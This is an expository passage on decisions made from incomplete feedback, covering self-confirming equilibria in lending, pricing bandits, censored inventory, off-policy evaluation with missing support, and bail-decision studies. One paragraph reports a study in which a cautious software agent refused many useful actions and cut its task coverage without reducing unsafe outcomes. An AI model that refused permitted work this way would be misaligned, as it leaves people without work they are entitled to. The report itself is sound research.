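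For the √n class, Devale and colleagues' algorithm first drops every rule that would accept only a few of the remaining cases, since ignoring such a rule can cause only a few mistakes. It then accepts the case that the largest share of the remaining rules would accept. If that case is bad, all those rules are wrong, so each mistake eliminates many rules.

### A lender that never finds out

Suppose a loan earns 3 if the borrower repays and loses 7 if he defaults. At a repayment rate of p, the average loan earns 3p − 7(1 − p), so lending breaks even at 70 per cent. The lender believes that a group repays at 60 per cent, but the true rate is 80 per cent. It expects to lose 1 per loan and rejects the whole group. Each loan would have earned 1 on average, so over 2,000 applicants the lender forgoes 2,000. Because it made no loans to the group, it has no repayment data that could correct its belief.

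A trial of 100 loans would estimate the repayment rate with a standard error of 0.04. If the rate is 60 per cent, as the lender believes, the trial loses about 100. If it is 80 per cent, the trial earns about 100, and the chance that 70 or fewer borrowers repay and the lender wrongly gives up is only about 1 in 100. The chance that a group repaying at 60 per cent looks profitable is between 1 and 2 in 100. Suppose the lender is sure that the rate is one of these two. Allowing for both errors, the trial is profitable on average if the lender gives the higher rate a probability of more than about 6 per cent.

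If the lender is too optimistic about a group, it discovers its mistake by lending. Suppose it expects 80 per cent of the group to repay and only 60 per cent do. It sees about 40 defaults in the first 100 loans instead of 20, and stops lending to them. The mistaken beliefs that persist under one-sided feedback are therefore mostly pessimistic.

A lender need not start out pessimistic. It might make ten loans to a group and continue only if at least seven borrowers repay. About 12 per cent of the time, it would abandon a group whose true repayment rate is 80 per cent, and it would then get no further evidence about that group.

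### Self-confirming equilibrium

Game theorists call a situation like the lender's a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) considers players who meet repeatedly and learn from what they see. In equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best response to his beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the course of play. His beliefs about moves that nobody makes can be wrong. The equilibrium can then repeat indefinitely, because no player ever observes anything that contradicts his beliefs.

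The lender's policy fits this definition. Rejecting everyone is the best response to a repayment rate of 60 per cent, and the lender is right about everything it observes, which is that rejected applicants leave without a loan. But the policy and the applicants' true habits do not form a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, because the policy is not the best response to what applicants would really do with a loan.

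Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, trace a well-known problem in economic policy to the same kind of false belief, one about what would follow from an untried action. The Lucas critique is the warning that relationships estimated from past data may break down when a government changes its policy. A government that changes policy because of a false belief soon gets data on the new policy, but if a false belief keeps it from changing policy, it gets no evidence that the belief is wrong.

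Knowledge of other people's interests can sometimes rule out such beliefs. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) point out that self-confirming equilibrium doesn't restrict players' prior beliefs, so it leaves out predictions a player could make from his opponents' payoffs. For example, a lender holding collateral worth far more to the borrower than the debt can expect him to repay if he is able to, even if it has never lent to anyone like him.

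### Rothschild's seller

The lender in the example never ran a trial, but even a decision-maker who experiments exactly as much as is worthwhile can end up with the wrong choice forever. The classic argument is in Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974). According to *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, he showed that a monopolist who does not know the demand for his product often faces a problem like a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers that pay out at unknown rates. Rothschild's seller chooses among a finite number of prices, has no final period, and gives less weight to later profits. Even the best possible policy does not guarantee that he eventually learns the true demand.

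An invented example shows why. A seller can charge each customer a familiar price, which earns 0.5 per customer, or a new price, which earns 1 if the customer buys and 0 otherwise. The chance of a sale at the new price is either 0.8 or 0.2, and the seller initially considers the two equally likely. The seller gives profit from each customer 90 per cent of the weight given to profit from the one before. Each sale at the new price multiplies the odds that the chance is 0.8 by 4, and each failed sale divides them by 4.

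When failures outnumber sales by one, the new price has a 20 per cent chance of being the good one, and another try is still worth the expected loss. When they outnumber sales by two, the chance is about 6 per cent. The expected loss from another try then exceeds the discounted value of what the seller might learn, so he returns to the familiar price. After that he gets no new evidence, so he has no reason to change his mind. Even if the new price is better, he abandons it with probability (¼)², or one in 16.

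A more patient seller makes this mistake less often. If he values each customer's profit at 99 per cent of the previous one's, he waits until failures outnumber sales by three, and the probability of the mistake falls to one in 64, but it stays above zero at any fixed discount rate. Easley and Kiefer (1988) and Aghion and colleagues (1991) extended Rothschild's result to more general sets of possible prices.

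Rothschild's seller is rational to stop experimenting, since more experiments would lower his expected discounted profit. Regret weights all rounds equally, so a learner with low regret over a long run has to keep experimenting after this seller would stop.

Many sellers don't experiment deliberately at all. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* studies a seller who knows that one of two demand models is correct, updates his beliefs after each customer, and always charges the price that looks best at that moment. He learns only by accident. In this invented case, he starts with even odds between two models and can charge 8, 10 or 12:

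| Price | Chance of sale if demand is steep | Chance of sale if demand is flat | Expected revenue at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70% | 52% | 4.88 |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 5.00 |
| 12 | 20% | 47% | 4.02 |

The seller charges 10. Half the customers buy at that price under either model, so their decisions never change the odds he gives each model, and he keeps charging 10. But he would earn 5.60 per customer instead of 5 by charging 8 if demand is steep, or 5.64 by charging 12 if it is flat. Charging 8 to 100 customers would reduce his expected revenue by only 12 and would usually show which model is right. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* proves that, under one additional assumption, a constrained version of his pricing policy keeps the total expected loss below a fixed amount, however many customers arrive.

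### Bidding and stocking

An advertiser who bids for space on a web page learns what a visitor is worth only if he wins. Suppose the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so each advertiser's best bid is his own estimate of the value. If the advertiser thinks a visitor is worth 0.40 and the highest rival bid is always 0.50, he loses every auction. If the true value is 0.80, he forgoes a profit of 0.30 each time and never gets an outcome that could correct his estimate.

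Winners can also be mistaken when the rules hide the other bids. In an auction where the winner pays his own bid, someone who always wins at 1.00 may believe that 0.95 would lose, even though nobody else bids more than 0.60. Fudenberg and Kamada note that self-confirming equilibrium assumes players see how each round ended. If they see all the bids, the winner soon notices that he overpays, but if he learns only that he won, his belief can last. Hiding the bids therefore allows more kinds of mistakes to persist.

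Shops that run out of stock have a related problem. *In-Context Learning for Data-Driven Censored Inventory Control* (Mukherjee, Pham and colleagues, 2026) models a shop that chooses how much to order each day and then sees its sales and whether demand exceeded its stock. Statisticians call this demand censored because when it exceeds the stock, the shop doesn't learn by how much. Each unsold unit costs h and each unit of unmet demand costs b. The best order covers demand on a fraction b/(b + h) of days. If b is 2 and h is 1, the shop should run out one day in three.

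The shop is better off than the lender because it can tell which way to adjust its order without knowing how many customers went away. A sell-out means a slightly larger order would have been better, and leftovers mean a slightly smaller one would have been. If the shop raises its order by two small steps after each sell-out and lowers it by one after each day with leftovers, the order will settle around the right level, since the steps cancel out when the shop sells out one day in three.

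A forecaster that ignores this signal can underestimate demand. Chen, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring*, analyse a learner that estimates average demand from a mixture of older complete records and recent days without a shortage. Demand is lower on days without a shortage, so the estimate is too low whenever shortages occur.

For example, if demand is spread evenly between 0 and 100, b is 2 and h is 1, the best order is about 67. A shop that orders the average, 50, sees complete demand only on days when demand is below 50, and demand on those days averages 25. If old and new records have equal weight, the next estimate is 37.5. The order keeps falling until it reaches about 33, and the shop then runs out two days in three. Without the old records, the order would halve each time and approach zero.

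Chen and colleagues propose that the learner estimate the size of each shortage and react more strongly the longer a run of shortages lasts. They tested this on records of computing demand from Alibaba's cloud service, hiding any demand above the capacity the learner had chosen. They report up to 50 per cent less service degradation than competing methods. Because the test replayed past demand, customers could not respond to shortages by going elsewhere.

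Mukherjee and colleagues instead train a model to fill in the missing demand. Each day, their program generates a complete demand history that fits the recorded sales and sell-outs, then places the order that would have been best for that history. The orders vary with the generated histories, and some are large enough to reveal more demand. With a perfect model, regret grows at about √T, and errors in the model add to it. The model still needs evidence or assumptions about high demand. If a shop has never stocked more than 50 units, no one can tell from its sales records alone whether demand on a sell-out day was 60 or 600.

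### When the rule changes the applicants

So far, the learner's decisions have affected what it sees but not the people it judges. In lending they can affect both, because a loan may improve or damage the borrower's credit score and thereby change who applies next year. Researchers use the term performative prediction for prediction rules that change the population they apply to. (Applicants may also change their data on purpose to get a yes.)

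A common response is to retrain the rule on fresh data after each change. If the learner sees every outcome and the population does not react too strongly to the rule, retraining converges to a stable rule, meaning one that is best for the population that results from using it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that this guarantee can fail if the learner sees outcomes only for accepted applicants.

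The counterexample works even if the population never changes. Nine in ten applicants are of type −1, the rest are of type +1, and everyone would repay. The lender's model has a single parameter θ, between 0 and some maximum B, and can rate type +1 as more likely to repay than type −1 but not the reverse. With full data, the best choice is θ = 0, which gives both types a 50 per cent chance of repaying. At any positive θ, the lender accepts only type +1. All of them repay, so retraining on their records pushes θ up to B. If B is 5, the model then gives type −1 a less than 1 per cent chance of repaying. The model is too crude to describe these applicants properly, but the example shows that retraining can move a rule as far from the best choice as the model allows.

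Valdrighi and colleagues address this problem by giving each rejected applicant a range of possible repayment rates and training against a cautious estimate of the loss within that range. Narrower ranges guarantee that the method stays closer to the stable rule, though Valdrighi and colleagues do not prove that it converges. To narrow the ranges, they assume a limit on how fast repayment rates can change between similar applicants. For example, if the limit is 15 percentage points per unit of credit score and applicants at the lowest accepted score repay at 50 per cent, those one unit below must repay at between 35 and 65 per cent.

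In a simulation based on US credit scores, the lender judged 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, and each person's score rose or fell after the decision. By the end, the average range for rejected applicants was 16 to 24 per cent. The cautious method's results stayed close to those of a lender that saw every outcome. It also came closer to that lender's stable rule than any alternative tested, including retraining only on accepted applicants. The loss barely changed when the assumed limit was 50 per cent too high or too low.

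Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that a lender with a strict cutoff cannot learn the limit from accepted applicants alone, because repayment might change abruptly just below the cutoff. In one version of the experiment, they estimate the limit from a small group of applicants whom the lender accepts at random.

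## What can past records say about choices that were never made?

A hospital with a new rule for choosing treatments can use old records to estimate how well the rule would have worked before trying it on patients. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. The logging policy is the rule that produced the records, and the target policy is the new rule. Each record lists the situation, the action, the reward and, ideally, the probability with which the logging policy chose that action.

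The records contain only bandit feedback, which is the reward for the decision that was made. An analyst can use that reward when the target policy would have made the same decision, but otherwise has to infer the missing reward from other records.

### Three estimators

Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, compare three ways of doing this. The direct method fits a statistical model to the records and uses it to predict what the target policy would have earned. If q̂(x, a) is the predicted reward of action a in situation x, and π(a | x) is the probability that the target policy takes that action, the estimate from n records is

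$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a)$$

This method's weakness is that its model may be wrong. The model fits best for choices the logging policy made often, but the target policy may mostly make other choices.

Inverse propensity scoring uses only real rewards. It weights each one by the ratio of the target policy's probability to the logging policy's probability, π<sub>0</sub>:

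$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

The spam filter that asked about one email in ten used the same kind of weighting. To see why it is right on average, let q(x, a) be the true mean reward of action a in situation x. The average weighted reward in that situation is

$$\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a\mid x)>0}\pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,q(x,a)$$

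$$=\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a\mid x)>0}\pi(a\mid x)\,q(x,a)$$

The logging probabilities cancel, which leaves the target policy's own average. But the sum covers only actions that the logging policy sometimes takes, because the others never appear in the records. It equals the target policy's true value for certain only if the target policy takes no action outside the logging policy's support. (The argument also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced the old decisions, which is doubtful for judges who act on what they see in the courtroom.)

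Even with support, rare actions make the estimate noisy. Suppose the logging policy gave each of 10,000 patients a 1 per cent chance of treatment B, the target policy gives B to everyone, and B succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The hospital can expect about 100 records of B, and each success adds 0.01 to the estimate. If 110 patients happen to get B and it succeeds for 99 of them, the estimate is 0.99, although the success rate among those patients is 90 per cent. The standard error is about 0.09, compared with 0.003 if the hospital had given B to all 10,000 patients.

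The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the weighted records to correct them:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a)+\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\big(r_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

If the model correctly predicts 0.9 for B, 99 successes in 110 records match this prediction, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 0.9. The standard error falls to about 0.03. If the model wrongly predicts 0.5, 90 successes in 100 records add 0.01 × (90 − 50), or 0.4, which raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.9. If the model is right but the recorded probabilities are wrong, the corrections still average zero. The estimator is therefore right on average if either the model or the recorded probabilities are right.

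The doubly robust estimator is not always the most accurate of the three. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, simulated a software agent that chooses among office tools and compared each estimate with the result of actually running the policy. With a simple linear model of the full reward, the average error was 0.014 for the direct method and 0.027 for the doubly robust estimator. When the environment changed after Li had fitted the model, the direct method's error was 0.095. The doubly robust estimator, which used records from the new environment for its corrections, had an error of 0.023.

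Long sequences of decisions make the noise far worse because the weights for each step multiply. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) show in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* that the average squared weight can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the logging policy tosses a coin to choose between two actions at each of 20 steps, and the target policy always takes the first, only about one record in a million matches the target policy at every step.

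### What the estimate leaves out

More records reduce noise, but they do not help with an action that the logging policy never takes. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the bias of inverse propensity scoring is then

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a\mid x)=0}\pi(a\mid x)\,q(x,a)\right]$$

This is the negative of the expected reward that the target policy would get from untried actions, because the estimate scores every untried action as zero.

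Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records, with rewards between 0 and 1:

| | Cases | Actions in the records | Target policy | Mean reward under target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | A and B | some of each | 0.7 |
| Serious | 1,000 | only A | always B | unknown, between 0 and 1 |

The routine cases contribute 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, to the target policy's average reward. The serious cases contribute between 0 and 0.1, so the true value lies between 0.63 and 0.73. Inverse propensity scoring gives about 0.63, and more records only bring the estimate closer to 0.63.

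The error is at most 0.1 when the average counts every case equally, but it can be much larger when serious cases count for more. If each serious case matters 50 times as much as a routine one, the routine cases contribute 6,300 to the total and the serious ones contribute between 0 and 50,000, so the total is between 6,300 and 56,300. The range is this wide because the records cover only about 15 per cent of what is at stake, even though they cover 90 per cent of the cases.

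Suppose the old policy earned 0.6 on average in both groups, for a weighted total of 35,400. The target policy does better by 900 on routine cases. Over all cases, it could do as much as 20,900 better or 29,100 worse, and we can't tell which from the records.

Scoring untried actions as zero is cautious in this example only because zero is the worst possible reward. If the hospital subtracts 1 from every reward, so that rewards run from −1 to 0, the same method gives −0.27, which is 0.73 on the original scale and the best case instead of the worst. A program that searches for the policy with the highest estimate will then favour untried actions. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with a good policy worth −0.1 and a bad one worth −0.7. If the bad policy takes untried actions 60 per cent of the time, the estimate can omit up to 0.6 of its losses, and both policies then have an estimate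 of −0.1, even with unlimited data.

A simple check for this problem is to average the weights. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that, in expectation, this average equals 1 minus the share of the target policy's choices that are untried actions. In the hospital's records, the average would be about 0.9, so about a tenth of the target policy's choices have no support. Some analysts divide the estimate by the average weight to reduce noise. Here that would raise the estimate from 0.63 to 0.70 and hide the lack of support, because it assumes that B works as well in serious cases as the target policy does in routine ones.

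### Ways to handle untried actions

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies. The first is to forbid any action that the logging policy never took in the same situation. This removes the bias, but the hospital can then never give B to a serious case, even if B works well in slightly milder ones. The method is safe only in the sense that the hospital can evaluate the resulting policy, which performs well only if the logging policy already tried good actions in every situation.

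The second remedy is to fill in a reward for each untried action, using either the lowest possible reward or a model's prediction. The doubly robust estimator uses the model's prediction automatically, since there are no records of untried actions to correct it. If the model predicts a reward of 0.7 for B in serious cases because B earned 0.7 in routine ones, the weighted total is 41,300, of which about 35,000 is extrapolation. The name "doubly robust" is misleading here, because correct logging probabilities no longer protect against a wrong model.

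The third remedy allows untried actions but limits how often a policy may take them. The analyst enforces the limit with the average weight, so the method needs neither a reward model nor a full description of the old policy. However, the limit applies to the share of cases, not to their stakes. A limit of 2 per cent would let the hospital give B to 200 serious cases, which carry about 17 per cent of the total stakes.

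Sachdeva and colleagues tested these methods on labelled images and credit-card fraud records, which they converted into bandit data. They set any logging probability below 1 per cent to zero, which left some actions untried for some inputs. Limiting untried actions and the doubly robust estimator both did well on the two datasets, while forbidding untried actions did poorly. When the researchers withheld some input features from the reward model, the methods that relied on it did much worse, but the limit on untried actions was unaffected. The researchers could tell which methods worked because they knew the correct answers in both datasets, whereas a hospital that has never given B to a serious case can't make that comparison.

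A newer method, *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025), calculates the weights from a person's earlier situation instead of the current one. Suppose a group of patients were all in the same condition last month. Today some are routine cases, who sometimes get B, and the others are serious cases, who always get A. The group's records contain both treatments, so the weights are defined. The method uses the routine patients to measure the reward model's error for B, then applies the same correction to the serious ones. It is unbiased if the error depends only on last month's condition and the treatment. The hospital can't test that assumption on serious patients because none of them got B.

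*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves that identifying the effects of untried actions requires either new data in which someone tries them or an assumption that connects them to tried actions.

### Bounds instead of a single number

An analyst who doesn't want to guess can report the range of values that fit the records. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind in 1990. If rewards lie between l and u, and the target policy takes untried actions in a share s of cases, then

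$$V_{\text{supported}}+s\,l\;\le\;V\;\le\;V_{\text{supported}}+s\,u$$

where V<sub>supported</sub> is the part of the value that comes from actions with support. For the hospital, these are the bounds of 0.63 and 0.73. The value is partially identified, and the width of the range, s(u − l), stays the same however many records the hospital collects under the old policy.

Records often contain actions that were taken only rarely. The analyst then has to choose a threshold below which to treat an action as untried. *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between noisy weights and reliance on a model. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) uses worst-case bounds below the threshold instead of a model. These bounds are informative when the group below the threshold is small compared with the effect in everyone else.

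Further assumptions can narrow the range. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, use the same kind of limit that Valdrighi and colleagues placed on repayment rates. The average reward μ(x) of an action in situation x may change by at most L for each unit of distance between situations. Every situation x<sub>j</sub> where the action has support then limits its reward in an unsupported situation x:

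$$\max_j\big[\mu(x_j)-L\,d(x,x_j)\big]\;\le\;\mu(x)\;\le\;\min_j\big[\mu(x_j)+L\,d(x,x_j)\big]$$

Here d is the distance between two situations. Suppose the hospital scores severity from 0 to 1. It has tried B on cases up to 0.7, where B earns 0.7, and all the serious cases score 0.8. For simplicity, suppose that only the cases at 0.7 matter for the bounds:

| Largest change in reward per 0.1 of severity | B's reward in serious cases | Weighted total | Compared with the old policy's 35,400 |
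|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 0 to 1 | 6,300 to 56,300 | undecided |
| 0.2 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 31,300 to 51,300 | undecided |
| 0.05 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 38,800 to 43,800 | target policy is better |

The target policy is certain to be better as long as the reward changes by less than about 0.12 per step of 0.1. Khan and colleagues recommend using the method this way, working out how smooth the rewards would have to be for the decision to be right and then judging whether that is plausible, instead of fixing L in advance.

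They tested the bounds on an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page from 2009. Yahoo had chosen the featured articles at random, so the researchers could check their results against data with full support. They dropped records to imitate a more selective logging policy, then evaluated policies that showed a wider choice of articles to more users. Between 4 and 17 per cent of the data points lacked support. Predictions from a fitted model alone overestimated the click rates. With L = 1, the smoothness bounds were 73.5 to 91.5 per cent narrower than Manski's, depending on the policy. For one policy, the bounds guaranteed a click rate of at least 4.5 per cent if L was at most 0.5.

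Records can show that a proposed L is too small but not that it is large enough. In another test by Khan and colleagues, on yeast data, the fitted rewards stayed within the limit L = 2 in every run with 1,000 samples but in only 11 per cent of runs with 10,000. They stayed within L = 3 in every run at both sample sizes. Even so, the reward might change abruptly where the logging policy never tried the action, as with the lender's cutoff.

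Assuming smoothness also makes the ends of the range harder to estimate. Manski's bounds use only averages, so ten times as many records cut the mean squared error to a tenth. Under the smoothness assumption, the analyst has to estimate the reward at particular points, and with five features the same improvement can take about 3,000 times as many records.

Other prior knowledge can also narrow the range. If the hospital is sure that B works no better in more severe cases, then B's value in serious cases is at most 0.7, and the total is at most 41,300. The lower bound stays at 6,300.

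### When only the difference is identified

A decision-maker choosing between two policies needs to know the difference between their values, and can sometimes learn it from the records without learning either value. Suppose two new rules both give B to every serious case and differ only in how they treat routine ones. Each rule's weighted total has an uncertainty of 50,000, but the unknown reward of giving B to serious cases is the same in both totals, so it cancels when the hospital subtracts one from the other. With unlimited records, the hospital could determine which rule is better.

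Li states the general condition. If all that the analyst knows about untried actions is that their rewards lie between l and u, the difference is identified only if both policies take each untried action with the same probability in every situation. Otherwise, the difference has a range of width

$$(u-l)\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a\mid x)=0}\big|\pi_1(a\mid x)-\pi_2(a\mid x)\big|\right]$$

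where π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>2</sub> are the two policies. If one rule gives B to the serious cases and the other gives them A, the width is 50,000 in the hospital's weighted units. If one gives B and the other gives C, which is also untried, the width is 100,000, since either could be perfect while the other is useless.

The hospital can therefore improve its policy by adopting the target policy where the records support the comparison and keeping its old treatment everywhere else. It would use the new rule for routine cases and A for serious ones, gaining 900 over the old policy. Li tested a version of this on public tool-calling tasks after removing support for a quarter of the options, and the difference from the existing policy was identified in all five runs. A policy that declined to act whenever support was missing had no runs in which the difference was identified, because the existing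 policy did act in some of those situations and the value of those actions was unknown. Its range of possible differences averaged 0.21, wider than the 0.13 for a policy that ignored the missing support.

The estimate of an identified difference can still be too noisy to use. In all 15 of Li's runs on public data, the lower limit of the cautious estimate of improvement was at or below zero, so Li could not certify that a new policy was better in any of them.

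### Is it better to be pessimistic?

A pessimistic learner chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed value given the records, which is the minimax-optimal policy. If the hospital assumes nothing about smoothness, B's reward in serious cases could be as low as 0, so the hospital keeps using A, which earns 0.6.

A program that picks the option with the highest predicted reward tends to pick one that the model overrates. If ten untried treatments are all worth 0.5 and the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest prediction will average about 0.65. Past decision-makers may also have had reasons for avoiding an action. Sachdeva and colleagues note that logging policies are likely to leave out actions with low rewards, since this reduces harm to users during data collection.

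A pessimistic learner can, however, reject a good action indefinitely, like the lender that turns away a whole group. If B would earn 0.9 in serious cases, the hospital loses 15,000 in reward per 10,000 cases by keeping A. If B would earn 0.1, keeping A earns 25,000 more than using B would. Pessimism guarantees a minimum reward, but it doesn't minimize the largest possible regret. The hospital would do that by giving B in 40 per cent of serious cases, which limits the regret across all serious cases to 12,000 whatever B would earn. The regret could reach 20,000 if the hospital always used A, and 30,000 if it always used B.

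How much a decision-maker loses by being pessimistic depends on how well the records cover the possible situations and actions. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that a pessimistic method finds the best policy in certain linear problems if the coverage is good enough. The paper notes that the method fails if some actions are untried and the rewards of different actions have no parameters in common, because evidence about one action then gives no information about another.

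Experiments give pessimism limited support. In the tests by Sachdeva and colleagues, assigning untried actions the lowest possible reward usually worked better than forbidding them, but worse than limiting them or predicting their rewards. Li tried a cautious version of the software agent, which acted only if it had at least five records from comparable situations and subtracted a penalty when its models disagreed. In noisy conditions, adding this caution to the doubly robust version reduced its average reward from 0.50 to 0.34 and the share of tasks it acted on from 74 to 43 per cent. Unsafe outcomes were no rarer, occurring in 0.88 per cent of all tasks with the caution and 0.81 per cent without it.

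Li explains that the agent rejected many useful actions because few records matched their exact circumstances, and that disagreement among the models did not reliably reveal out-of-date approvals. The agent's caution came from a rule of thumb with no theoretical guarantee, so the result is evidence against one cautious design, not against pessimism in general. The case for pessimism is strongest when the worst outcome is severe and the familiar action is known to be acceptable. It is weak when the familiar action is doing badly or nobody has measured its results.

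### Actions never tried and outcomes never recorded

If an action has no support because nobody tried it, the hospital can change its logging policy. Suppose it gives B to a random tenth of the next 1,000 serious cases and records the results. If B succeeds about 70 per cent of the time, the 100 trials will give an estimate of that rate with a standard error of about 0.05. The uncertainty in the weighted total falls from a range of 50,000 to a standard error of about 2,300. If B turns out to be useless, the trials will have lost 3,000.

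Tran-The and colleagues combine such trials with old records. Their program relies on the records for actions with plenty of data and experiments only with the rest. If 8 of 10 actions are well recorded, the regret from experimenting grows at about √(2T) over T rounds, instead of √(10T) for a learner with no records. Errors in the old estimates add to the regret bound in every round where the program uses those estimates, so this part of the bound grows linearly with T unless the records are very accurate.

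Sometimes a deterministic logging policy creates a kind of natural experiment. If the hospital gives B to patients with a severity just below 0.7 and A to those just above, the two groups are nearly identical, so comparing their outcomes shows how much better B is at that point. Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023) use this idea in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* to evaluate a coupon policy at Mercari, an online marketplace. They predicted that offering the coupon to more customers would raise revenue by more than the coupons cost. Evaluating an arbitrary policy this way requires assuming that the difference in outcome between two actions is the same in every situation. Without that assumption, the method is useful mainly for small changes to the cutoff.

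None of this helps if the outcome is never recorded. Suppose the hospital discharges all its serious patients and never learns what happened to them. If it assigns A and B at random, both have support and every logging probability is known, so the average weight will be close to 1 and the check for untried actions will not detect a problem. But inverse propensity scoring multiplies each weight by a reward, and these patients have no recorded rewards. Even the old policy's value is unknown, and its weighted total could be anywhere from 5,400 to 55,400.

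Varying treatment more would only add records with blank outcomes, so the two-world argument would still apply. The hospital would have to contact some patients to find out how they are, which raises the separate question of whose outcomes are worth paying to learn.

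## What do courts, employers and hospitals show about unseen outcomes?

A hospital can telephone patients it has discharged to find out how they are, but some outcomes can never be observed. If a judge jails a defendant until his trial, no one can know whether he would have come to court if released. Nor can anyone know how a rejected job applicant would have performed, or whether a patient who died after doctors withdrew treatment would have survived with it. Researchers can sometimes find similar people who received a different decision and see what happened to them. Otherwise they have to impute the missing outcomes, filling them in from a model or expert opinion.

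### Judges with different standards

In an American bail hearing, the judge has to predict what the defendant will do if released. A computer program can make the same prediction from court records, but it is hard to compare the two. Suppose 200 defendants have identical records. The judge releases the 100 whose relatives come to the hearing, and 10 of them miss their court date. She jails the other 100, of whom 50 would have missed theirs. A program trained on the outcomes of the released defendants would estimate a failure rate of 10 per cent for all 200 and recommend releasing everyone. That rate implies 20 missed dates, but there would be 60. The relatives' attendance is private information, meaning a fact that affected the judge's decision but is not in the data.

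Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a way around this problem, called contraction, in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). It relies on courts where chance largely determines which judge hears a case, so that lenient and strict judges have similar caseloads. In this invented example, each judge hears 1,000 cases:

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Lenient judge, then program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 900 | 800 | 800 |
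| Released and missed court | 180 | 150 | 130 |

The program ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk and hypothetically jails the riskiest 100. If 50 of those 100 missed court, 130 of the remaining 800 did too. The strict judge also released 800 defendants, and 150 of them missed court, so the program chose the extra 100 detentions better than she did. Everyone the program releases really did go free, so the comparison uses only real outcomes and the lenient judge's private information can't distort the count.

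Contraction cannot evaluate a rule that releases more people than the most lenient judge did. It also evaluates the judge and the program together, because that judge's 100 detentions stay in place. A program deciding alone might release some of those 100 people, and nobody knows how they would behave. The estimate is noisy if the most lenient judge heard few cases.

### Bail decisions in New York

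In the best-known application, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a program on more than half a million New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Its main task was to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, the risk that judges must consider under New York law.

Some of the findings come directly from real outcomes. Judges released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the program rated as the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56.3 per cent of those released failed to appear. Kleinberg and colleagues also compared stricter judges with more lenient ones. They found that the additional defendants whom stricter judges jailed came from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just from the riskiest defendants whom lenient judges would have released.

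The most widely quoted results rely on imputed outcomes. In a simulation, the program reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing missed court dates. Some of the defendants it would release had been jailed by judges, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how they would have behaved. They first assumed that these defendants would behave like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics, then checked how the results changed if the jailed group was riskier. The first assumption would be badly wrong in the example of the 200 defendants.

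Kleinberg and colleagues found some evidence that private information helps judges little on average. They trained a second program to imitate the judges, using only the records. Decisions based on its predictions were better than the judges' own, which suggests that the other influences on the judges made their decisions worse overall. A few judges may still use private information well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who receive a program's recommendation and may override it. They estimate that 10 per cent of the judges do better than the program when they override it and 90 per cent do worse, and that most overrides by the second group are no better than random.

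A randomized trial gives less encouraging results for programs. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses the method that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed for such trials. Suppose a court shows the judge a program's recommendation in 1,000 randomly chosen cases and withholds it in another 1,000. The judge releases 800 people in each group. With the recommendations, 690 of them appear in court and 110 do not. Without them, 680 appear and 120 do not, so the recommendations lead to 10 fewer wrongful releases. Let N be the number of people in each group who would appear if released. N is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. The judge wrongly jails N − 690 people with the recommendations and N − 680 without them. Subtracting cancels N and shows about 10 fewer wrongful detentions with the recommendations.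 As with the hospital's two new rules, we can calculate this difference but not the total for either group.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a points-based risk score for randomly chosen cases. They found no improvement in the accuracy of the judge's decisions about cash bail, and following the score alone would have produced worse decisions. The score was much simpler than the program in the New York study, so the two results do not contradict each other. But a gain in a simulation for one court is weak evidence that a different program would help in another.

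### Can a judge's choices reveal a mistake?

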